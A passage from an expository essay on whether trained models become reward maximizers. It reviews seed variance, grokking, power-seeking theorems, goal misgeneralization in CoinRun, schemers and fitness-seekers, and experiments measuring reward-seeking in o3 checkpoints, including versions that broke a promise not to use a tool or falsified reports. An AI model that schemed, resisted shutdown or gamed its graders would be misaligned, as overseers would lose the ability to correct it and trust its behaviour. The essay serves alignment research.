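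Some differences between seeds come only from which questions happen to be on the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates the size of this effect from 1,000 training runs each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. For the smaller size, which McCoy and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test, but only an estimated 0.21 on the whole population of possible questions. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between the models. A range of 66 points is far too wide to come from the choice of test questions.

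### Pretraining that later training does not undo

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found that a model's starting point can put it at a lasting disadvantage. They trained some models on Python code from random weights, and others on ordinary text first and then on code. Training on text first helped a lot when there was little code. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of code, it helped about as much as having 1,000 times more code.

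Models with a million parameters did better starting from random weights than from pretraining on text once they had more than about 100 million characters of code to train on. The small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much code as a model of their size would need to get within about 1% of its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification* and compared pretraining to a bad initialization that the model has trouble recovering from. They had not tuned the training settings for pretrained models, and they thought that better settings might remove the effect and that large models might not show it. The result is therefore a clear example of path dependence in small models but weak evidence about large ones.

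### Seeds in language model pretraining

*PolyPythias* (2025) is the largest public test of how random seeds affect language model pretraining. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Including the original runs, this gave 50 runs of 143,000 steps each. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, where the loss spiked.

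Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models use all four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurred because the models were all making the same mistakes. It probably does not reflect shared knowledge, because the models had hardly begun to answer correctly.

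The timing of changes in the weights was much more consistent. In the model with 160 million parameters, statistics of the weights shifted from one phase to the next at around steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, each with a standard deviation of at most 1,600 steps across seeds. In the two abnormal runs, the weights departed from the usual sequence of phases well before the test scores worsened. Even so, the researchers could not reliably predict how a seed's final score would compare with the others until at least step 120,000 of 143,000.

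Individual abilities are less predictable than average scores. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same Pythia runs to find out when each model could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned this, depending on the seed, but the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned it with all ten seeds. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The ability usually appeared abruptly, when some of the model's *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on, began to select the right ones. Copying the attention patterns of 16 such heads into the previous checkpoint immediately produced most of the improvement.

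A small model that lacked the ability at step 143,000 might have acquired it with more training. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore exist only because training stopped before the slower models acquired the ability.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) saw the same split between success and failure in 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter language model. They gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all copies failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies learned the format and others did not, with few in between. Above 20%, they all learned it. A model three times as large learned it consistently at 10%. The copies differed most when the data contained barely enough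 questions for the model to learn the format.

### Evidence that runs develop alike

The strongest evidence against path dependence concerns *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help predict whatever followed it then. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they could predict when these heads form from two settings of the training run:

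number of updates ≈ 574,000/(B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of text passages in each update and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should form after about 2,800 updates, and with 512 passages after about 780. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. When the researchers repeated six of the configurations with two more seeds, the timing hardly changed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise reports that a small model trained with four different seeds passed from one stage of development to the next at nearly the same times.

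Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of a copying ability varied with both seed and model size. The apparent conflict with these results may arise because the two groups measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues measured where the heads attend in random repeated text, while Baherwani and colleagues checked whether a model's top prediction for one particular prompt was correct. A model may form induction heads at the predicted time and still lack something else that the prompt requires. Induction heads are also useful in almost any text, so training strongly favors forming them in every run.

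### Grokking as a late transition

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and then, often much later, abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers often study it in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Grokking is the clearest example of a late transition that changes what a network learned early.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that nearly all of its networks memorized their examples within about the first 1,000 of a million training steps. Raising the effective learning rate again could trigger grokking at any point in training. This suggests that whether early structure, such as this memorization, survives depends on how later training proceeds.

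Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, asked whether a network that groks ends up different from one that improves steadily. They kept the data, architecture and regularization the same, and induced grokking by making the initial weights larger. They trained networks on two tasks: modular addition, and classifying small black-and-white grids from a physical model of magnetism as ordered or disordered. On both tasks, the networks learned the same features whether they grokked or improved steadily. In the magnetism task, for example, they learned to compute the energy of a grid.

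However, some networks stored these features more efficiently than others. In modular addition, some steadily trained networks could lose many more weights than grokked networks without losing accuracy. In an extreme case, deleting 95% of a steadily trained network's weights reduced its accuracy by 5%. The difference disappeared with larger batches of data, and the magnetism task showed no clear relationship of this kind. The training route therefore affected how networks encoded a solution in some setups, but there was no sign that it affected which features they used.

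Networks with the same features can combine them in different ways. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks trained on modular addition split between two algorithms, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza". In its own experiments, on networks with about 12,000 parameters, changing the type of processor or the order in which it added numbers was enough to change whether a particular seed grokked. These changes affect only rounding, and they made no detectable difference to the share of seeds that grokked, which depended on the setup.

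### Rich-get-richer dynamics in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so its starting habits affect the data it learns from. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score θᵢ, and the model's probabilities are proportional to e^θᵢ. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward then changes the scores at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the answer's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. If answers 1 and 2 both earn the reward r, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes at the rate

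d log(p₁/p₂)/dt = (p₁ − p₂)(r − r̄)

As long as some answers still fail, r is above the average, which is why ordinary gradient ascent increases the lead of the more common answer. Suppose two methods of solving a problem always work, everything else fails, and the model starts out using the methods 6% and 4% of the time:

| | Method A | Method B | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6% | 4% | 90% |
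| When 90% of answers succeed | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| When 99% succeed | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| When 99.9% succeed | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |

The ratio between the two methods has grown from 3:2 to more than 30:1, even though they always earned the same reward. Under the replicator equation, it would have stayed at 3:2.

The research group Geodesic simulated the same situation with updates based on small samples of answers. Even when both methods started out equally common, one often took over because it happened to appear more in the first few samples. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced the effect. In another of the group's simulations, a model contained a helpful and a harmful pattern of thinking that produced the same behavior in training. The success rate in training rose the same way whichever pattern started out more common, but the initial mix determined how the model behaved in new situations.

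The early lead doesn't last forever if the less common behavior earns more reward. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 9% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, and cheats 1% of the time, for a reward of 1. Training at first reinforces honest solutions about seven times as strongly as cheating, because they are more common. The model may therefore become mostly honest, but in this idealized setting, enough further training always leads it to cheat. An early advantage can determine how a model behaves when training stops early, even if it doesn't determine where longer training would lead. Geodesic stresses that such toy models do not prove that large language models behave this way.

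### How the starting model affects what reinforcement learning finds

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested the effect of starting habits in language models they had trained from scratch on simple puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The probability that the lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice, so an ideal player switches to the hammer after two failures. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining games showed this switch, then trained the models with GRPO.

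When the switch appeared in one of every 23 relevant decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of answers learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training reduced these models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key. Across 210 runs with nine puzzle rules, 138 learned to switch for none of the rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. The same starting model could succeed with one group size and fail with another.

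A run's chance of learning the skill could be predicted before training from the number of groups of answers likely to include a successful switch. A run with about 10 such groups had a one-in-ten chance, one with 35 had an even chance, and one with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. The number needed varied with the training recipe, but the count remained the best predictor in models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters.

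The number of runs that learn the switch also depends on how long training lasts. In the condition where the games showed the switch once in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times the original training budget. The starting model had therefore made the switch too rare to find before training stopped, but not impossible to learn. When the researchers continued 30 failed runs, 21 learned it. One long run also worked better than restarting with the same total budget. The long run succeeded for 9 of 10 seeds, while eight short runs from the original model produced at least one success for only 3 of 10.

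Models trained from different starting points can also reach similar scores in different ways. *EASE-KV* (2026) describes policies that choose among settings for allocating memory. The policy trained from a warm start chose setting 0 in 85% of cases and scored 75.5%, while the one trained from scratch chose −4 in 81% of cases and scored 73.5%.

### Which properties seem fixed early

The effects of early training seem to last longest in properties that make no difference to the training objective. For example, the objective does not correct a preference for one of two equally rewarded methods, or a rule for sentence pairs that never appear in training. Such properties can depend on the starting model and on chance in the first updates, and more training of the same kind may strengthen them. The region of parameter space where an image classifier ends up also seems to be fixed early, within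 the first fifth of training or much sooner.

Average scores and the formation of widely useful circuits also vary little between normal runs with different seeds, but for a different reason. They seem to depend on the data, the model's size and the training settings, and only a little on the history of a particular run.

Early training does not seem to determine whether a model acquires rare or difficult abilities. Small models may acquire them late or not at all, but extra training, more relevant data or a larger model often removes the difference between lucky and unlucky runs. Ossification is the main exception, though the original work left open whether it would occur in large models.

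Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Larger models will probably vary less in ability, because that variation already shrinks with size in these experiments. It is less clear whether they will also vary less in traits the objective does not measure, since when two methods earn the same reward, the reward does not favor either one, whatever the model's size.

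## What near-optimal performance does and does not imply

Someone might reply that early stopping hardly matters if a model earns almost all the reward it could, because we can then treat it as a maximizer, just as a builder treats an almost flat floor as flat.

This is a good reply if we care only about the average reward over the training situations. But suppose each training episode gives a reward between 0 and 1, and one episode in a million contains an unusual situation, such as a chance to switch off a monitoring program. A model that acts optimally in all the other episodes will have an average reward at most 0.000001 below the maximum, whatever it does in this one. If the situation later arises in half of all episodes, the same model's average reward could be as much as 0.5 below the maximum.

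More generally, let ε be the gap between the model's average reward and what it would earn by doing the best thing in every situation. If a situation occurs in a share *p* of the training episodes, the model's average loss in those episodes is at most ε/*p*, because it can't make up for losses there by doing better than the best elsewhere. For a gap of one millionth, the limits are:

| Share of training episodes with the situation | Largest possible average loss in those episodes |
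|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the limit is the whole range of the reward, so the average score doesn't constrain the model's behavior. By the same reasoning, the reply works when no situation becomes much more common after training. If none becomes more than ten times as common, for example, the average shortfall can't grow more than tenfold.

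Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. A test of 100,000 episodes drawn from the training mix has a 90% chance of missing the one-in-a-million situation. The reward scale limits the loss in any one episode to 1, but it does not limit the harm the model could do in that episode.

Earning close to the maximum reward also doesn't determine which option a model chooses when two options earn almost the same reward. If a model loses half a millionth of its reward by letting someone shut it down, a model that always allows shutdown and one that always resists can both be within a millionth of the maximum. Theorems about what optimal agents do may therefore not apply to nearly optimal ones.

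### Power-seeking theorems for optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents in a *Markov decision process*. This is a model of a world with a set of possible states, in which the agent's action in the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

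POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state *s*, V*(s) is the largest total reward an agent can expect when starting there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

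The main result concerns agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Suppose an agent must end up in one of three states forever, one of which is shutdown, and the states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for any reward function, provided that the agent could settle in at least one state other than shutdown. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and leave out ties between shutdown and the best alternative, shutdown is optimal in at most half of the remaining cases.

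Like Grafen's Links 1 and 4, this result concerns only the optimum. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. "Most" also means most of the shuffled reward functions, counted equally, whereas developers choose theirs with some care.

Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the theory to policies within ε of the optimum. If one action leads to more power than another by a large enough margin, it still does so when we measure power by what a near-optimal agent could achieve. But the theorem only compares where the actions lead, so a near-optimal agent might not take the one that leads to more power.

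### Replacing optimality with other assumptions

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) does not assume optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and selects between two groups of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if we can turn each setting that leads to A into *n* settings that lead to B by shuffling its entries, without ever producing the same setting twice. If so, among all the shuffled versions of a setting, at least *n* times as many lead to B as to A. In the example with three final states, *n* is 2.

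Many procedures that are far from optimal meet this condition, including one that picks an outcome at random, but a procedure that always picks A does not.

One of their examples involves only a finite amount of training. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can begin with any of five actions. A simple learner tries them for a fixed number of rounds and then keeps the one that seems to earn the most reward. The reward settings that make this learner favor the group of four actions over the remaining one outnumber those that do the opposite by at least four to one. This tendency therefore doesn't require convergence, but it isn't very informative, since a player choosing at random would also take one of the four actions 80% of the time.

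The more interesting tendencies depend on how well an algorithm explores. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to its rewards can make it leave. A better algorithm might reach a room with a sword. It would stay in the first room if the key there were worth more than the sword, and leave if we swapped the two rewards. Stopping training early can therefore prevent the theorem from applying, because an agent that has not learned to reach an outcome can't be retargeted toward it.

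Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure approaches a limit with such a tendency, the procedure will also have the tendency from some finite time onward. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify how long training must last. The model in the earlier example, which started with a one-in-a-million chance of giving the best answer, was also approaching an optimum but was still wrong 98% of the time after 10 units of training.

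Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent need not adopt reward as its goal. They also call it speculation that different reward functions would give real agents different internal goals.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this gap by keeping the training reward fixed and asking which goals the agent might have learned from it. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals at random and faces a choice about shutdown in a state it never visited during training.

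Suppose shutdown is best under one of these goals. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If its expected visits to such a state total more than one, even after discounting later visits, shutdown can be best only if the reward for shutdown is higher than the reward for that state. Swapping the two rewards then makes it better to stay on. With *n* such states, there are *n* possible swaps, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the shuffled goals, or 90% when *n* is nine, lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

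The argument depends on the discount factor, γ. If an agent reaches a state on its second step and stays there, its discounted visits to that state add up to γ/(1 − γ). The argument works when γ is 0.9, which makes this sum 9, but not when γ is 0.4, which makes it only 0.67.

The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, no negative rewards, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The swaps must also leave the goal compatible with training. This condition can fail if an action the agent rejected in training would have led to one of the new states, because raising that state's reward could make the rejected action the best one.

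The theorem's most restrictive assumptions for our purposes are that the agent has learned a goal and that its training behavior was optimal for that goal. Krakovna and Kramar therefore still assume optimality, but for the learned goal instead of the training reward. The theorem does not cover an agent that follows a collection of habits or pursues its goal badly. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is also doubtful, because what a model learns first, and how easily, can favor some goals over others.

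In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad assesses what such theorems imply about existential risk and raises five challenges to them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents with many different goals would seek power, but questions how much it predicts, because we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer. Prediction becomes easier if an agent has a chance to gain near-absolute power. This is a reasonable middle position. The theorems show that power is useful for many goals, but before applying them to a trained model, we need evidence that the model has a goal and is good at pursuing it.

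### CoinRun

A model can also earn a perfect score while learning the wrong goal. In a well-known experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained small networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In test levels where it could be anywhere, the networks generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

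Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so no amount of further training on those levels would have favored getting the coin over going right.

The agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in only 2% of the training levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost up to 2% of its reward, which was evidently enough for training to correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to follow the coin anywhere after training on levels that placed the coin at random within their rightmost 20%. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels without information about reward. So developers can fix the failure without much difficulty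 once they know which situations to add. They can't add a situation they haven't thought of, and if it arises in one training episode in a million, the reward for getting it right may be too small to make a difference.

Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that it is hard to guess which goal an agent has learned. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward.

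Two parts of the same system can learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor moved the agent straight through it in all 114 cases, past the spot where the critic's estimate was highest.

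Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. In one, the agent was heading for some square, and in the other, it was following fixed rules without a goal. When an agent walked to the place where its target used to be, their method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. When an agent got stuck after starting from a new place, the probability was about 7%. The method detects behavior that looks goal-directed, so it can identify something like an as-if maximizer of the wrong quantity but can't show whether the agent represents that quantity internally.

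### Motivations that earn the same reward

The behavioral selection model, from the December 2025 forum post discussed earlier, uses a chain of causes to explain how different motivations can earn the same reward. For example, a programming model's reward might be the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from another model. A motivation influences the model's actions, which lead to the passed tests and good ratings that produce reward. Reward then strengthens the motivation, giving it more influence over how the model behaves when people use it, and that behavior affects the world.

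The post's three kinds of top-scoring model aim at different points along this chain:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or something closely tied to being selected, such as keeping their influence over later behavior.
- **Schemers** want some later effect of having influence, such as a world with more paperclips.
- **Well-weighted mixtures of narrower aims** combine things that lead to reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater, in just the right proportions.

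Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures may behave identically in training and very differently afterward. A schemer would probably seek long-term power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A mixture might try to take over the world or carry on as it did in training, depending on what is in it. Even two fitness-seekers can differ. Suppose developers credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful behavior to see whether it will accept. A model that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse, because developers who saw it accept would try to train that behavior away.

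The motivation that developers intend may not be among the most highly rewarded. If some tests contain errors, a model motivated only to write correct code receives less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. How quickly training removes the lower-scoring motivation depends on the size of the difference in reward. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two patterns' strengths changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. If a reward-seeking pattern starts out 100 times weaker than the intended one but receives 0.01 more reward, it takes about 460 units of training time to become equally strong. With a difference of one millionth, it takes about 4.6 million. In a real network the patterns share parameters, so this is only a rough guide. A model can therefore be very close to the maximum reward because the intended motivation scores almost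 as well as reward-seeking, and training may stop long before the small difference matters.

The post compares its method to Bayesian inference, which combines a hypothesis's initial plausibility with how well it fits the evidence. The reward that a motivation earns corresponds to the fit. Its initial plausibility depends on factors such as what the model learned in pretraining, how simple the motivation is, and how much reasoning it needs. Several of these factors conflict. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes scheming more likely if each goal is equally easy to learn. But a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal, while a model with suitable habits can act without that reasoning.

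The author also concedes that the approach won't help much if training shapes motivations step by step, with each change depending heavily on the last. For example, a model that is penalized early on for one kind of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Some evidence on early training suggests that training does work this way, at least for traits that make little or no difference to the reward.

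### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that selection gave organisms *adaptations*, mechanisms that solved problems their ancestors faced repeatedly. When an animal's behavior promotes its fitness now, it does so because those mechanisms are operating in conditions that resemble the past in the relevant respects. Tooby and Cosmides later summarized this view by calling individual organisms executors of adaptations rather than maximizers of fitness.

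For instance, a biologist who took the maximizing view literally would try to explain why someone salts her eggs by asking how this increases her fitness. One who held the rival view would ask what mechanisms make people like salt, and how well those mechanisms served people when salt was harder to get.

Tooby and Cosmides trace the maximizing view to a confusion between two kinds of feedback. Selection keeps variants that reproduce more, which somewhat resembles the pursuit of a goal. Some animals also have mechanisms that pursue goals, such as keeping warm. Someone who confuses the two may conclude that animals pursue fitness. Tooby and Cosmides accept maximization as a useful thought experiment, provided biologists remember it is a metaphor.

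Both descriptions can be true of an as-if maximizer. A chess program executes instructions, and by doing so it picks the moves with the highest estimated value. The first description is about how the program works and the second is about what it achieves. But the descriptions make different predictions when conditions change. An organism that is an as-if maximizer of fitness across all conditions should adjust its behavior to new ones, while an organism that is executing adaptations should keep doing what used to work, as the key-collecting agent did.

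*Reward is not the optimization target* applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. He argues that training that selects for high reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. That an agent pursues reward does not follow from its having been selected for reward alone, since the same reasoning would wrongly imply that evolution produced animals that pursue inclusive fitness.

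Some algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but Turner points out that the proofs require the agent to explore thoroughly. An agent that tried everything would eventually try an addictive drug, find it extremely rewarding, and travel across the world to get more. It might also destroy itself. A capable agent that avoids such experiments never learns from their rewards, so the theorems do not apply to it. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan ahead with an explicit model of the world. The usual methods for training language models are policy-gradient methods.

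The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor the first policy over time. He added that incomplete exploration would not prevent this unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

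Steve Byrnes, another participant, suggested how a model might keep its original aim anyway. Suppose that reward and task completion match in the first examples, and the model comes to care about the task. Once it understands its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where reward and task completion differ, as a person avoids an addictive drug. This could work if such cases are rare and easy to recognize. But another participant argued that small differences turn up all the time. If so, the model can't avoid them, and the strategy is less likely to work.

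The disagreement is partly about how often and how much reward and task completion differ in training. Christiano's argument is strong when the differences are frequent and large and training is long, while Turner's is strong when they are rare or the model never tries the behavior that would reveal them. Neither argument is enough to establish what any particular model pursues.

### Whether broad competence favors general aims

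Habits may explain how an agent copes with a few familiar tasks, but they seem a poor explanation for a model's success on tasks unlike any it has seen. The behavioral selection model contains an argument of this kind. A model has no suitable habit when it first meets a new type of task, but if it can work out what would earn reward, a general aim such as reward-seeking will produce a good answer, and training will strengthen that aim. For a similar reason, language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorizing each text.

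This could have a large effect. Suppose training includes 1,000 equally common types of task. A habit that helps with only one type can gain strength in one episode out of 1,000, whereas a general aim can gain strength in all of them. Turner accepts that a varied curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, but adds that training selects equally strongly for doing the tasks themselves.

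The argument is weaker if the tasks differ only on the surface. Developers may use a handful of reward functions for thousands of tasks, and one narrow aim for each function could then be enough. Habits are also faster than working out from first principles what will earn reward. Once a habit earns nearly the full reward for a type of task, a general aim can add little more there. A model could also have a general aim and still rely on habits in familiar situations.

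We also can't infer a model's general aim from its broad competence. The training levels in CoinRun varied too much for memorizing a sequence of moves to work, and the agents learned something more general, which was to move right. Langosco and colleagues think that an agent needs varied training before it can misgeneralize a goal, since without variety it only memorizes moves and fails in new places. More variety can eliminate a wrong aim only if that aim reduces the agent's reward in some training situations. It would not eliminate the aim of a schemer that always earned full reward in training, however varied the tasks.

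## Whether longer training makes models pursue reward

Christiano argues that gradient descent should come to favor reward-seeking. If he is right, a model could be turning into a reward-seeker even while it falls short of the maximum reward. To test this, researchers need several checkpoints from the same training run and a way to measure how strongly each one pursues reward.

Such measurements are difficult for the reason CoinRun illustrates. A model that aims to help users and a model that aims for a high score write the same code whenever the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards helpful code. Looking for cheating isn't enough either. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward-hacking*, which means taking unintended actions that earn high reward. An agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing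 game hacks its reward without having any concept of a grader. A model that decides not to rig a test because a grader would probably detect it is seeking reward without hacking it.

### Teaching a model conflicting beliefs

One way to separate the two motives is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

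The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them further on about 4,600 invented documents per belief, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that presented the belief as fact. The documents described what graders or users prefer but not how AI models behave, so a model could not simply copy the behavior from them. The researchers did not just put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may not believe the stated preferences or may suspect a test. For example, when they showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between a grader and a user, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

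A single new belief would leave the result ambiguous. In the programming language Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. If a model learns that graders prefer comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may have concluded that users prefer them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version. One learned that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

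gap = (share of programs with comprehensions in the first copy) − (share in the second copy)

If the shares are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows users has a negative gap. When averaging over several tasks, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds, because a share near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher.

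They repeated this with two other harmless choices of programming style and two more authorities, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They retrained 36 copies of every version of o3, two for each combination of six pairs of authorities and three choices of style. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

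The researchers then tried a choice that matters more. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not finish its programming task without the tool. One copy had learned that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of cases in which each copy broke its promise:

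| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. In the first test, the late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw the documents, so learning that graders reward finishing the task hardly changed its behavior, while learning that they reward honesty changed it greatly. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

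### How far the o3 result can be trusted

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority. The main exception was the copy trained to please users, which appeared to side slightly with graders on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 points on one choice of style. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

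The later versions of o3 might have larger gaps only because they remember the documents better. The stable gaps between other authorities are some evidence against this, but they don't rule it out. If a model has slightly favored graders all along and has no preference among the other authorities, better memory for the documents will widen its gap in the grader's favor and leave its other gaps near zero. The researchers examined the memory explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change. The case for growing reward-seeking therefore rests mainly on those checks.

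The four versions also come from a single run, so they are not independent tests, and another run might have gone differently. The late version differs from the o3 that the public used because it lacked safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to treat the o3 trend as a general property of reinforcement learning, but it is only weak evidence that Olmo does not seek reward. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

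Evidence from Anthropic points in the same direction as the o3 result but is less direct. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which it never mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 experiment, classes these findings as grader awareness rather than measurements of reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and still do what the user wants.

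### A race between reward-seeking and local skills

Even if reward-seeking did increase in o3, it isn't obvious why it should, because a model can earn full reward from habits suited to each task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, presents a toy model of when reward-seeking wins. The model classifies every answer as reward-seeking or not, and uses three numbers for each *environment*, meaning a type of task with its own reward:

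- p is the probability that an answer is reward-seeking.
- S is the average reward of reward-seeking answers.
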